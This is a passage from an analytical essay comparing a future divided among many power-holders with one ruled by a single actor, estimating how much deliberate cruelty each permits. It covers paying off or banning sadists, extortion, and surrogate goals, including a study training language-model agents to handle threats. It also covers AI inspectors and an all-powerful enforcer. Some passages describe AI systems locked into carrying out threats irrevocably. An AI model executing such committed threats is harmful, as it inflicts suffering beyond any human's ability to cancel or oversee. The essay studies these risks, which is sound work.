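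Impunity is a more realistic reason for a threshold. The sadists in the noise experiment turned up the noise against someone who wouldn't fight back. A shareholder might worry about his neighbours' disgust or their armies, while a ruler of everything has no neighbours to worry about. But a shareholder whose neighbours ignore what he does has as much impunity as a ruler, however small his share.

### What past atrocities suggest

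Nobody has had resources on this scale, so the nearest evidence comes from past rulers. One participant in the obedient-AI debate, who expects secure rulers to become kinder, thinks famines from mismanagement did at least ten times as much damage as malice, depending on how one counts deaths that a ruler accepted but didn't want. He attributes Mao's campaign against sparrows to incompetence, and the killing of Native Americans for their land to greed.

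Deliberate cruelty was also common. Buhler points to the elaborate public torture of ancient Rome, medieval Europe and the Spanish Inquisition, and classes it as tribal or retributive sadism. Macé and colleagues think a wish to harm outgroups played a large role in genocides and war crimes.

Insecurity could explain part of this, since public torture also frightens enemies and rebels. Buhler suggests that a desire to see enemies suffer may have evolved because it helped people intimidate and defeat them. But a desire can persist after it stops being useful. The 2019 review reports that players in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again, so the revenge can't protect them. It also reports that vengeful people often feel less safe than others. Jackson and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't seek revenge for protection, though optimists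 might take it as a sign that safety would calm vengeful people.

The value of *e* depends only on what malign people do, though the optimist may well be right about what caused most deaths. Death tolls can also be a poor measure of cruelty, because a torturer may want his victims alive. And if abundance removed greed and error but not hatred, the people who hated would have far greater means than any past tyrant had.

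With abundant resources, *e* would probably vary enormously from one malign person to another. Most would want a limited number of victims and use a negligible part of what they owned. A few, such as a sadist who wanted as much suffering as possible or a fanatic who saw sinners everywhere, might use all of it. Nobody knows the real proportion, but suppose one malign person in a hundred uses everything they own for cruelty, while the others use almost nothing. The average *e* is then about 0.01 if *q* is 1, and about 10 if *q* is 1,000.

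Someone who wants to minimise expected suffering should therefore count mainly malign people with unlimited appetites when comparing *p* with *s*. Among contenders for supreme power, they may be more common than malign people who would be satisfied with a single dungeon, because those people have little reason to seek control of the universe. In a divided future, unlimited appetites would lead people to buy distant galaxies that nobody else wanted. Someone who wants no hell to exist anywhere, however small, also has to count malign people with limited appetites, and a thousand shareholders would almost certainly include a few of them.

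## Can the others restrain a malign minority?

Nobody could stop a malign sole ruler, whereas a malign power-holder in a divided future would face others who together own nearly everything. They might pay him to give up cruelty, or enforce a ban on it. But he could also extort them, and a threat to torture someone can work even if the person making it is not a sadist.

Anyone comparing a divided future with a single ruler should therefore look at the *effective malign share*, the fraction of all resources that people end up using to cause suffering on purpose. The term and most of the arithmetic below don't come from the literature. Suppose malign people own 1% of the future and would use all of it for cruelty. If their neighbours prevent nine tenths of this, the effective share is 0.1%. If nobody stops them and other people use another 1% to carry out threats, the effective share is 2%.

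The table shows the share of cruelty that neighbours would have to prevent for a divided future to have less expected malign control than a future under a sole ruler. It uses the earlier middle estimates, which assume that one adult in a hundred is malign.

| Sole ruler | *p* | Prevention needed with equal shares (*s* = 1%) | Prevention needed when shares follow wealth (*s* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
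| Ordinary person with strong screening | 0.2% | More than 80% | More than 90% |
| Picked by lot | 1% | Any at all | More than 50% |
| Winner of a peaceful contest | 3% | None | None |
| Winner of a violent contest | 9% | None | None |

Restraining a malign minority matters most when the alternative to a divided future is an unusually trustworthy ruler. If the alternative is whoever wins a contest for power, division is better even without restraint, unless threats add enough cruelty to outweigh its advantage.

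### Paying malign people to stop

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria worries about farm animals and Paul worries about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it. Ord also includes trades in which only one side has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays strangers to become vegetarians. Paying a sadist to leave people alone would be a trade of this one-sided kind.

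Suppose a malign person owns 1% of the future and values other uses of it, such as palaces, half as much as cruelty. If his neighbours give him another 1% on condition that he hurts nobody, he has twice as much to use for things he values half as much. He is no worse off, and he would gladly accept a slightly larger share. If his palaces do nobody else any good, his neighbours give up 0.01 to prevent harm of 0.01*k*, where *k* is the combined weight. The deal therefore makes the future better whenever *k* is above 1. If *k* is 10, the value of the future rises from 0.89 to 0.98.

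The amount his neighbours must give him rises quickly as the alternatives to cruelty become less attractive to him. Someone who values other uses a tenth as much as cruelty needs ten times his original holding, so his neighbours would have to give him another 9% of everything, which is worth it only if *k* is above 9. Someone who values them a hundredth as much would need the entire universe.

The neighbours may also have to give the palace-lover more than the minimum he would accept. With *k* at 10, they would be better off giving him anything up to 10% of all resources than letting him torture people with his 1%. Ord points out that the terms of a moral trade depend on how the parties negotiate, and that they may lose much of the possible gain in the process. Here, he can demand more if the neighbours care more about the victims' suffering.

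Some sadists might accept a substitute for real victims. Forethought describes hybrid goods, which satisfy two sets of values with the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members have both. Similarly, a sadist who mainly wants the experience of hurting someone might accept convincing puppets that feel nothing, which his neighbours could supply with very few resources. A sadist who wants real suffering would refuse the puppets or insist on proof that they could feel.

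Someone who wants only cruelty can't be paid to give it up, because he would spend the money on more victims. Ord shows that people with opposite views on an issue can still trade if they agree about something else. For example, a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each planned to give $1,000 to rival campaigns can both give it to Oxfam instead. A pure sadist has no other goal to share with his neighbours, so if they all agreed to stop wasting resources on fighting each other, he would spend what he saved on torture.

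Suppose half of the malign 1% would accept payment on the terms of the first example and the other half want only cruelty. Buying out the first half would lower the effective malign share to 0.5% and, with *k* at 10, raise the value of the future from 0.89 to about 0.94. But the half that accepts payment is probably the less dangerous one, because people with an unlimited desire for cruelty have little reason to sell.

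Trade can also make things worse. Ord accepts that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. He thinks widespread moral trade would be unlikely to do more harm than good, because each deal would usually please some outsiders too. But a sadist could buy prisoners, or the right to run cruel experiments, from someone who didn't care, and both would be satisfied even though the victims weren't party to the deal.

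### False claims and bad incentives

Buyers also have to know what they are getting. Ord separates two kinds of trust. The first is trust that the other party will keep the bargain. Victoria can ask to see what Paul eats, and people making larger deals can put down deposits that they lose if they cheat. The second is trust that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the bargain, and contract law can't help with that. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway. Ord thinks this is easiest to judge among friends and over short periods, but a deal over a galaxy would probably be with a stranger and last a long time.

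If neighbours pay people not to be cruel, harmless people have a reason to claim that they want to be cruel. Suppose that the owners of another 3% of the future pretend to be sadists, and that everyone who makes the claim receives a payment equal to his own share. The cost rises from 1% of all resources to 4%, while the harm prevented stays the same. If the recipients' extra spending benefits nobody else, paying is then worthwhile only when *k* is above 4. A few people might also make themselves cruel to qualify.

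Ord discusses a milder case, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts doing so in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He answers that people would stop making such offers if they came to believe the offers made things worse overall. This is less reassuring when the victims are real people in agony, because each payment to a real sadist might be right on its own even if the habit of paying produced more sadists.

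A person who says "pay me or I will start" has gone from trading to making threats. The test is whether he would do the harm even if it didn't affect anyone else's behaviour. A sadist would, but a pretender would do it only to make people pay.

### Threats and the people who carry them out

To illustrate the problem, Forethought imagines Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he considers worthless. Bob loses the resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out her threat. Either way, he would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

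Alice isn't malign in the sense used here, since she doesn't want animals to suffer and may be merely greedy. Executed threats can therefore push the effective malign share above *s*, and could create hells even in a world without sadists. They could also be unusually harmful for the resources they use, because an extortionist has reason to look for whatever his target would most hate to see, rather than suiting his own taste as a sadist does. Threats of torture would be particularly effective against people who give special weight to suffering.

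Forethought argues that executed threats could cancel most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. The break-even arithmetic is the same as for a malign share. If *k* is 99, executed threats that use 1% of all resources would cancel all the future's good, even if nobody were malign. The danger is greatest on views that count good and bad separately and limit only the good.

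No one knows how often anyone would carry out such threats. Forethought admits that it has not looked into the subject closely, despite its importance, and says that little has been published because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Will MacAskill, who wrote the paper with Fin Moorhouse, says in his summary that preventing threats might be quite hard and that, without prevention, the future could "even end up worse than nothing". He is generally optimistic about trade, but he leaves s-risks aside and calls this a big caveat.

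Once Bob has refused, Alice has no apparent reason to carry out her threat, because torturing the animals would leave her worse off. People may therefore believe her only if she has bound herself to carry it out, for example by giving an AI system instructions that she can't cancel. If Bob has made an equally firm commitment never to give in, and neither learned of the other's commitment in time, the threat goes ahead. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example without extortion, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something and learn too late that the other has done the same.

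Giving in to a threat keeps it from being carried out but moves resources to whoever made it. If that person is malign, *s* grows. A malign shareholder who starts with 1% and extorts another 1% can inflict twice as much cruelty. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to others even if no one ever carries out a threat.

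Division makes extortion possible because threats need at least two parties, each with something the other wants or fears. A secure singleton prevents extortion by or against the ruler within its own territory, since nobody else there controls any resources. Contenders could still threaten one another on the way to sole power, and a distant alien civilisation could threaten a singleton later. A malign ruler with sole power would have no use for threats, since he could torture anyone he chose.

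### Giving threats a harmless target

One idea is to give extortionists a harmless target. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Bob wants to extort Alice, who mainly fears being killed. She makes herself care just as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. If negotiations fail and he carries out the threat, he only produces a useless piece of platinum.

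Humans can hardly change their goals like this, but people could build AI systems with a *surrogate goal* from the start. The goal must come up rarely enough not to distract the system in ordinary life, and be separate enough from the system's real goals that nobody can threaten both with one act. Threatening the surrogate must also be about as attractive as threatening the real thing. If it is less attractive, extortionists may ignore it, or punish people for adopting it. If it is much more attractive, there will be more extortion.

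Baumann is clear that surrogate goals only make failed threats less harmful and don't stop the target from handing over resources. If 1% of all resources would otherwise go into executed threats and surrogate goals deflected nine tenths of them, the remaining threats would add only 0.1% to the effective malign share, but malign extortionists could still grow richer from what their targets hand over.

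Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two further obstacles. First, the extortionist may know that the original threat is easier for him to carry out, and then he will still use it. The target could make threats against the surrogate more attractive, but would then lose more to extortion. Second, the surrogate goal may not be credible, because people learn what someone cares about mostly by watching what he does. A person who makes no effort to prevent platinum spheres gives others little reason to believe that he hates spheres. Advanced AI systems whose goals could be inspected might avoid this second problem.

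Surrogate goals work poorly against sadists. Someone who threatens torture only to get money should be just as willing to threaten to create a platinum sphere. A sadist would rather carry out the real threat, because he would enjoy it or at least value the result. Tempting him to threaten spheres instead would require giving in to him much more often. Surrogate goals are best suited to greedy people, who may make most threats but are not the malign minority.

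Later work has generalised the idea to *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two sides might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code.

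In one of their examples, two people each have a program that chooses a meeting time, and both people get nothing unless the programs choose the same one. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each program chooses its owner's favourite, they clash. A program that can renegotiate starts by working out the default outcome. If that is a clash, it switches to the third time, provided the other program will do the same. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, without having lowered the original demand.

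DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player would be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this game. But the programs have to read each other perfectly, and players must expect that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni's more recent agenda lists several unsolved problems. Parties may make bigger demands once they know that failure will do less harm, much as insured people take more risks. They may insist on different improvements, which starts the bargaining problem again. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI system adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a developer who strictly forbids an AI to change its values could accidentally rule them out. He expects advanced AI systems to use these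 methods by default, but doesn't think it overwhelmingly likely.

The first experiments with surrogate goals are recent and small. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios. Each contains an ordinary threat, such as paying for adverts against the AI owner's business, and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted language models to give in to both equally often. Simply explaining the idea to a model worked poorly. Extra training worked well, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts, in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat and responds to the translation.

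The procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations involving burning money but no threat, it changed the models' answers by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the experiments didn't test whether a real extortionist would switch targets. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right response is much less clear when a threat also affects a third party, or when the target can fight back in other ways. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The results show that developers can make an AI respond as the theory requires in simple cases, but deflecting threats also depends on other conditions.

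### A single rule against torture

The neighbours could also forbid cruelty. Everyone would keep their own territory and values, subject to one rule that nobody may cause extreme suffering to another mind against its will. The rule would have to cover digital minds, because a sadist who controlled a galaxy would probably create his victims rather than capture them.

If a ban prevented 99% of the cruelty that the malign 1% would otherwise commit, the effective malign share would fall to 0.01%, well below even the 0.2% chance that a strongly screened ruler is malign. Unlike payment, a ban also works on people who want only cruelty, and it gives nobody a reason to pretend to want it. With *k* at 10, the neighbours would gain by spending up to almost 10% of all resources on enforcing the ban.

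The ban would need a good account of which minds can suffer. If it protected only humanlike minds, sadists could design victims with other kinds of minds. If it protected everything that behaved as if it were in pain, it would outlaw many games and films. People would also argue about those who chose to suffer, or about historians who wanted to simulate a medieval war in full detail. None of these cases is a good reason to permit torture, but lawyers defending torturers would cite all of them.

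### Who inspects a private galaxy?

Small hells would be very easy to hide. By one informal online estimate, solar panels covering a football field could power roughly 30,000 human minds at a time. An operation of that size would be invisible in a star system full of legitimate machines. If an operation used a whole star's energy, neighbours could detect its heat and infer how much computing was going on. But they couldn't tell whether anyone was suffering, because a paradise of the same size would give off similar heat.

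Inspectors would therefore have to examine the computations themselves. Most owners would hate to let a rival see their private affairs, though they might accept an AI inspector that could read everything but report only violations. If people already needed surveillance to stop new weapons, the same inspectors could look for torture. Another suggestion from online discussions is that a few superintelligent systems might own all the hardware and rent space on it to everyone else. These hosts would see what each tenant did. They might refuse certain uses or charge more for those they disliked, and a high enough charge for cruelty would have much the same effect as a ban.

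Across interstellar distances, enforcement that begins only after a crime is reported is nearly useless. If somebody opens a torture chamber a thousand light-years away, the news takes a thousand years to arrive and any response takes at least another thousand. By then, a million victims would have suffered for a combined two billion years. Inspectors would have to travel with the settlers and have the means to act without asking for orders. People would therefore have to build the inspectors and agree to ban torture before the first ships left.

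### Does a ban need something close to a singleton?

Neighbours might enforce the rule without any central authority. That would work if they could invade a cruel territory without excessive losses. If defence is much easier than attack in space, one determined owner could hold out against all of them. Even if an invasion would succeed, each neighbour might prefer to leave it to somebody else. States have often tolerated atrocities next door when stopping them would have meant war.

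A common enforcer with overwhelming force avoids these problems. It would make the world a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, but not in the narrower sense used here as long as power-holders still made all other decisions about their resources. But an enforcer strong enough to stop any torturer would also be strong enough to take everything, and a malign person might gain control of it. If the chance of this is 0.1% and the ban otherwise prevents 99% of cruelty, the expected effective share is about 0.11%, far below the 1% expected without a ban. If the chance is 2%, the share is about 2.01%, twice as high as without a ban.

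The safest enforcer would have a single task and no ability to take on others. Such an enforcer would be hard to build, because whoever decides what counts as torture can widen the task. Dividing control among many people would make the enforcer harder to capture, but might also let a few of them block action against a friend.

A more ambitious plan would merge the competing powers. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Moorhouse considers treaties in which the United States and China agree to share future power before either knows who would otherwise win. A commenter, OscarD, worried that lasting division between them would bring war and threats. He preferred one jointly built superintelligence that includes each country's values. That would solve the enforcement problem, since the machine would act for both sides. But because one system would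 control everything, a flaw in its values would affect the whole future.

### Would people agree to a ban and keep it?

Most people already abhor torture and would give up almost nothing under a ban. But if the ban required unanimous consent, any sadist could veto it or demand something in return for agreeing. A majority could impose it instead. It might be harder to get that majority to protect people who supposedly deserve to suffer, because the wish to punish wrongdoers is so widespread. Yet an exception for just punishment would leave the largest class of malign people free to act, and every fanatic would say that his victims were guilty.

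Agreeing on rules early may help. Moorhouse argues that some bargains are possible only while people don't know how the future will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house that lightning has already struck. Someone who might end up either powerful or helpless has a selfish reason to support a ban on torture, but that reason disappears once he is secure in his own galaxy. Early rules may be badly made, though. Moorhouse suggests ways to cancel deals that people had clearly misunderstood, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to him, proposed agreeing only on general principles and leaving the details to wiser people later. For a ban on torture, this would allow corrections as people learned more about digital minds, but it would also allow a later government to interpret the ban in a way that left it with no force.

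Forethought doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented damaging threats, or that such a system would last. People who expected to profit from extortion would have reason to resist it. An ordinary power-holder has little temptation to torture anyone for its own sake, but may want to be able to threaten it in a dispute. So a ban on torture would be more stable if it also covered commitments to torture, and if inspectors could find and cancel those commitments before they were carried out.

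Majorities might go on to ban much else. In his summary, MacAskill notes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might consider the best things money can buy. Inspectors who can find hidden suffering could also find unpopular pleasures. Suppose a ban and its misuse together lower the expected good in a divided future from 0.5 to 0.4, while lowering the effective malign share from 1% to 0.01%. The ban is then worthwhile only if *k* is above about 10. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view would accept it, while someone who gave suffering only modest extra weight would need to know how well a constitution could keep the majority from banning other things.

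### Should sadists have a say?

Malign people could also have a vote on the future instead of a territory of their own. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had become more like the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. He wanted to include everyone, because programmers who chose whose wishes counted would be seizing the future for themselves, and anyone they left out would have a reason to fight the project.

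Giving sadists a vote can be much less dangerous than giving them a share of the universe. Sadists who own 1% of the stars can fill them with victims if nobody interferes. Under Yudkowsky's original scheme, the AI acts only on strong agreement, and blocking an action takes less agreement than bringing one about. If 1% of people wanted hells and everyone else strongly objected, the AI wouldn't build any, even though the sadists had a full say. But if a large minority still believed after reflection that the guilty ought to suffer, it might also block the AI from enforcing a complete ban on cruelty.

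Negotiation could also replace voting. In the version that Cederborg criticised, a randomly chosen dictator takes over if talks fail, and that risk lets a small group that wants an extreme hell extort everyone else. The fault lies mostly in this fallback. If everyone instead kept an equal share under an enforced ban on torture, the same group would have nothing to threaten. But somebody would have to impose that ban before the talks began, and so settle the most important question without the sadists' consent.

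Yudkowsky's scheme allows that people might lose their cruel wishes if they were better informed. This is plausible for a fanatic who hates a group because he believes false stories about it, but less so for someone who simply wants others to suffer, since he may not be mistaken about any facts.

Excluding sadists would require a reliable test for sadism, and would encourage every faction to call its enemies sadists. It would be better to include them but disregard anyone's wish for somebody else to suffer. A sadist would then have as much influence as anyone over music, architecture and the use of distant galaxies. People who believe in retribution would complain that the AI was ignoring justice rather than cruelty, and there may be enough of them to defeat the proposal. The digital minds that a sadist might one day create could not vote for it, because they don't exist yet.

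## How does the number of power-holders change the risk?

Dividing power among three generals carries very different risks from dividing it among ten billion citizens. Suppose all power-holders have equal shares and each has a 1% chance of being malign, independently of the others. The expected share of power in malign hands is then 1%, whatever the number of holders, *n*. But the chance that at least one holder is malign is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises quickly with *n*.

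| Power-holders | Expected malign share | Chance that at least one is malign | Chance that most are malign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% | Practically zero |

If one person in a hundred were malign, the chance of at least one malign person among 69 power-holders would be about even. If only one in a million were malign, it would take nearly 700,000 holders to reach the same chance.

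Someone who wants no hell anywhere therefore has a reason to limit the number of power-holders, but only while it is below a few hundred. Beyond that, at least one is almost certain to be malign, so adding more barely changes the risk. Protecting against a total hell takes far fewer holders. With five, there is a 95% chance that none is malign and only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that most are. A handful of independent holders would largely satisfy both aims.

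For someone who wants to minimise expected suffering, the number of power-holders matters only if harm isn't proportional to the share of resources that malign holders own. Suppose the other holders can completely restrain malign holders who together own up to a tenth of all resources, but can't restrain them at all if they own more. Five equal holders are then no better than one, since a single malign holder would own a fifth. With ten holders, expected unrestrained malign control falls from 1% to about 0.09%, and with a hundred it is almost zero. But if each malign holder wants to cause only a limited amount of harm, however much they own, adding holders increases expected suffering because more of them are likely to be malign.

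### Forethought's estimate of the best number

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) estimates that 10,000 to 1,000,000 power-holders would be best for reaching a near-best future, if they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living people do.

Much of the case comes from the auction described earlier, in which bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, with equal resources on average, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the possible value. If there are neither, it achieves roughly nothing.

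Let *x* be the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas and *y* the fraction who are rivals. The expected value with *n* holders then works out as:

*x*/(*x* + *y*) × [1 − (1 − *x* − *y*)ⁿ]

The first factor is the share of distant space that bodhisattvas can expect if anyone wants that space, and the second is the chance that someone does. Adding power-holders raises only the second factor. Once that chance is close to 1, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

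Nobody knows the rates to within several powers of ten, so Forethought considers a wide range of them. Each tenfold increase in holders then adds roughly the same value, until the gains level off between 100,000 and a million holders. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop sooner, at about 1/*y* holders. If more than a tenth of holders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas hardly help.

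The answer is similar for moral public goods. Forethought guesses that people might value such a good anywhere from a millionth as much as their favourite private good to just as much, with every power of ten equally likely. Under the funding condition given earlier, a thousand holders would be enough to fund the good half the time, and a million would always be enough.

Better reflection needs fewer people. It may require equals to argue with and a power-holder who champions a rare moral insight, with superintelligent help in developing the arguments. However, Forethought expects that some holders will ask their AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and for millions of new ones. If one person in 10,000 would do this, having more than 10,000 holders would improve reflection little. A cruel creed could also find a champion this way.

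Forethought warns that its results are very sensitive to its guesses. Its models also leave out fairness and the tendency for worse people to seize power, and they assume that value is linear. Forethought thinks that correcting for these would probably favour more power-holders, so its best guess for the optimal number is above the range its models give. One practical conclusion is that preventing a coup by a small group matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as growing inequality of wealth.

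None of this accounts for cruelty. For a downside-focused person, the range estimates how *n* affects *g_P*, the expected good in a divided future.

### What a large group might pay for together

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives an example with $100 trillion to spend. People want some basic comforts, then simulated copies of themselves, and they care very slightly about a good that everyone shares. A sole ruler spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies of himself. Ten billion people who can't coordinate spend $4 trillion on comforts and $96 trillion on copies. If they can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good, because for each dollar a person gives up, the whole group puts ten billion dollars into it.

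Preventing torture could be a shared good of this kind, in which case a large number of power-holders would help to pay for inspectors. But each would rather let the others pay. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one refusal is enough to block it. If it needs only 90% to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary scheme that reliably solves this, and prefers a government that can tax. Without coordination, division may be worse than dictatorship, because a dictator can satisfy his private wants sooner and have more left for what everyone values.

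People can also pool resources for cruelty. Forethought mentions sadism and the excessive punishment of wrongdoers as possible shared goals. Suppose 10% of people want sinners to suffer, but each values this only a thousandth as much as spending on himself. As sole ruler, such a person would spend nothing on punishment. But among 100,000 power-holders there would be about 10,000 of them, and if they all spent their shares on punishment, each would get ten times as much satisfaction as if they had all spent them on themselves. A tenth of the future's resources might then be used to make people suffer.

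If the other 90% minded the punishment as much as the 10% wanted it, they could outvote the 10% or pay them to stop. Forethought doesn't expect harmful coordination to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed. It concedes that a group with shared goals may be easier to threaten, and that this could be bad for downside-focused people, who bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

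### When one person can harm everyone

The first table shows a constant 1% on the assumption that malign holders can hurt only the minds in their own shares. If one malign holder could hurt everyone, each new holder would add to the danger.

Forethought calls people who would wreck the whole future *destroyers*. One might start a race for space that wastes most of its resources. Another might trigger vacuum decay, or threaten to do so to extort concessions. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

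*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that deliberate vacuum decay is possible at around 25%, and considers it very unlikely to be possible with only the solar system's resources. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that if many independent actors spread across the galaxy, one of them will almost inevitably cause a disaster on that scale unless government is extremely effective. Forethought is less worried because it expects the other power-holders to foresee the danger and let nobody leave the solar system without a verifiable promise not to cause such a disaster.

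Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, again with every power of ten equally likely. Forethought values the future at zero if even one destroyer is present. Adding destroyers to the auction lowers the best number of power-holders to about 10,000.

Vacuum decay should score zero on the scale used here, because an empty universe scores zero. But someone who could reach everybody else's territory might torture the inhabitants instead of killing them. The next table keeps Forethought's guess about destroyers, sets the rates of bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each, and varies the value of a future that contains a destroyer. The calculations are not Forethought's.

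| Power-holders | Chance of a destroyer | Expected value if a destroyer's world is worth 0 | If it is worth −1 | If it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.47 |
| 100,000 | 31% | 0.34 | 0.03 | −2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 0.22 | −0.34 | −5.4 |

If a destroyer's world is valued at −1, about 10,000 holders is still the best of these numbers. At −5, the best number is a few thousand. Below about −9, every holder after the first lowers the expected value. When there are few holders, an extra one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and about a 1 in 92,000 chance of being a destroyer, so adding one does more expected harm than good if a destroyer does more than about nine times as much harm as a bodhisattva does good.

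This probably exaggerates the danger from cruelty. Most destroyers might be reckless or greedy, and only a few would torture everyone if they could. If one in a hundred would and the rest left the universe empty, the turning point would move from about −9 to about −900. People who weigh suffering very heavily, or who think sadists could produce it very efficiently, might still be past that point.

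The number of holders also affects how division compares with a dangerous ruler. In the earlier example, a ruler who had won a violent contest had a 9% chance of being malign, compared with a 1% malign share under equal division. If one malign person can seize control of everyone's territory, division keeps its advantage only while the chance of a seizure is below about 8%. With 10,000 holders, each could have at most about a 1 in 120,000 chance of being both willing and able to do it, and with ten billion holders the limit is about 1 in 120 billion. No psychological test could guarantee odds that low, so a very wide division is safe only if physics, defences or inspectors make a seizure practically impossible.

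Even well-meaning power-holders can do harm when each can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers altruists who can each take an action that affects everyone. If they all follow their own judgment, the action will happen more often than is best, because one person who overestimates the benefits is enough. *Unilateralist's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of introducing rabbits to Australia. It suggests that people talk to one another before acting, defer to the group or decide together. A sadist could ignore advice and norms of deference, so only a binding group decision would work against him.

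### Small groups that decide together

Suppose three people rule jointly by majority vote. Cruelty becomes policy only if at least two of them are malign. If each has a 1% chance of being malign, the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This is about a thirtieth of the risk with one ruler, and well below the 0.2% estimated earlier for an ordinary person who had passed a very good test. Because the three act as one, they are still a singleton in the sense used here, with a *p* of 0.03%.

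Nearly all of this protection depends on the three being independent. Forethought thinks similarity is an especially serious problem for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and have similar backgrounds, for example as employees of one AI company. If there is a 10% chance that the three are so alike that either all or none of them are malign, the risk of a malign majority rises to about 0.13%.

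How the power-holders reached power matters more than how many there are. If each of three had to win a violent contest and so has a 9% chance of being malign, the risk of a malign majority is about 2.3%. If one of them won and then picked the other two, he presumably picked people who would vote with him, so the risk is close to his own 9%.

Members may also get rid of one another. After Lenin's death, Stalin shared the leadership with Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1936 he had both of them shot. If a malign member could always get rid of the others, three rulers would be three times as dangerous as one, because the chance that at least one of them is malign is 3% rather than 1%. A single ruler picked at random would be safer than the committee if a lone malign member had more than about a one-in-three chance of taking over.

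### Majorities, vetoes and separate shares

The same three people could share power under other rules. The table assumes that they are independent, nobody purges anyone, and each has a 1% chance of being malign.

| Rule | Malign members needed for cruelty | Chance of any cruelty | Expected malign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act for all | One | 3% | 3% |
| Separate shares | One, within his own third | 3% | 1% |
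| Majority vote | Two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Unanimous consent | Three | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Separate shares keep expected malign control at 1%, while joint decisions can push it far lower. Requiring unanimity looks safest only if cruel acts need everyone's consent, so that any member can block them. If each member already has his own territory and the group needs unanimous consent to intervene, a malign member can veto his own punishment. With a hundred holders, there is a 63% chance that at least one would want to block a ban on torture.

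Majority rule has a different drawback: it outvotes rare good people along with rare bad ones. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the chance that two out of three rulers are bodhisattvas is about 3 in 100 million. With separate shares, even one bodhisattva could buy up distant galaxies that the others didn't want. People with a moderate exchange rate might reasonably accept some extra malign control in return, whereas strongly downside-focused people would prefer the vote.

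The power-holders could also combine the two rules by each keeping a separate share and using a majority vote only to decide whether to allow cruelty. With a thousand independent power-holders, a malign majority is practically impossible. But many of those who aren't malign may not care much what happens in someone else's galaxy, and a sadist could offer them a few star systems for their votes.

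## Would either arrangement last?

Dividing power keeps out a malign ruler only while power stays divided. If one power-holder eventually defeats or outgrows the rest, the world gets a singleton anyway, possibly a worse one than people would have picked at the start. A singleton that starts well may also get worse.

### Why wide access to AI might end in a struggle

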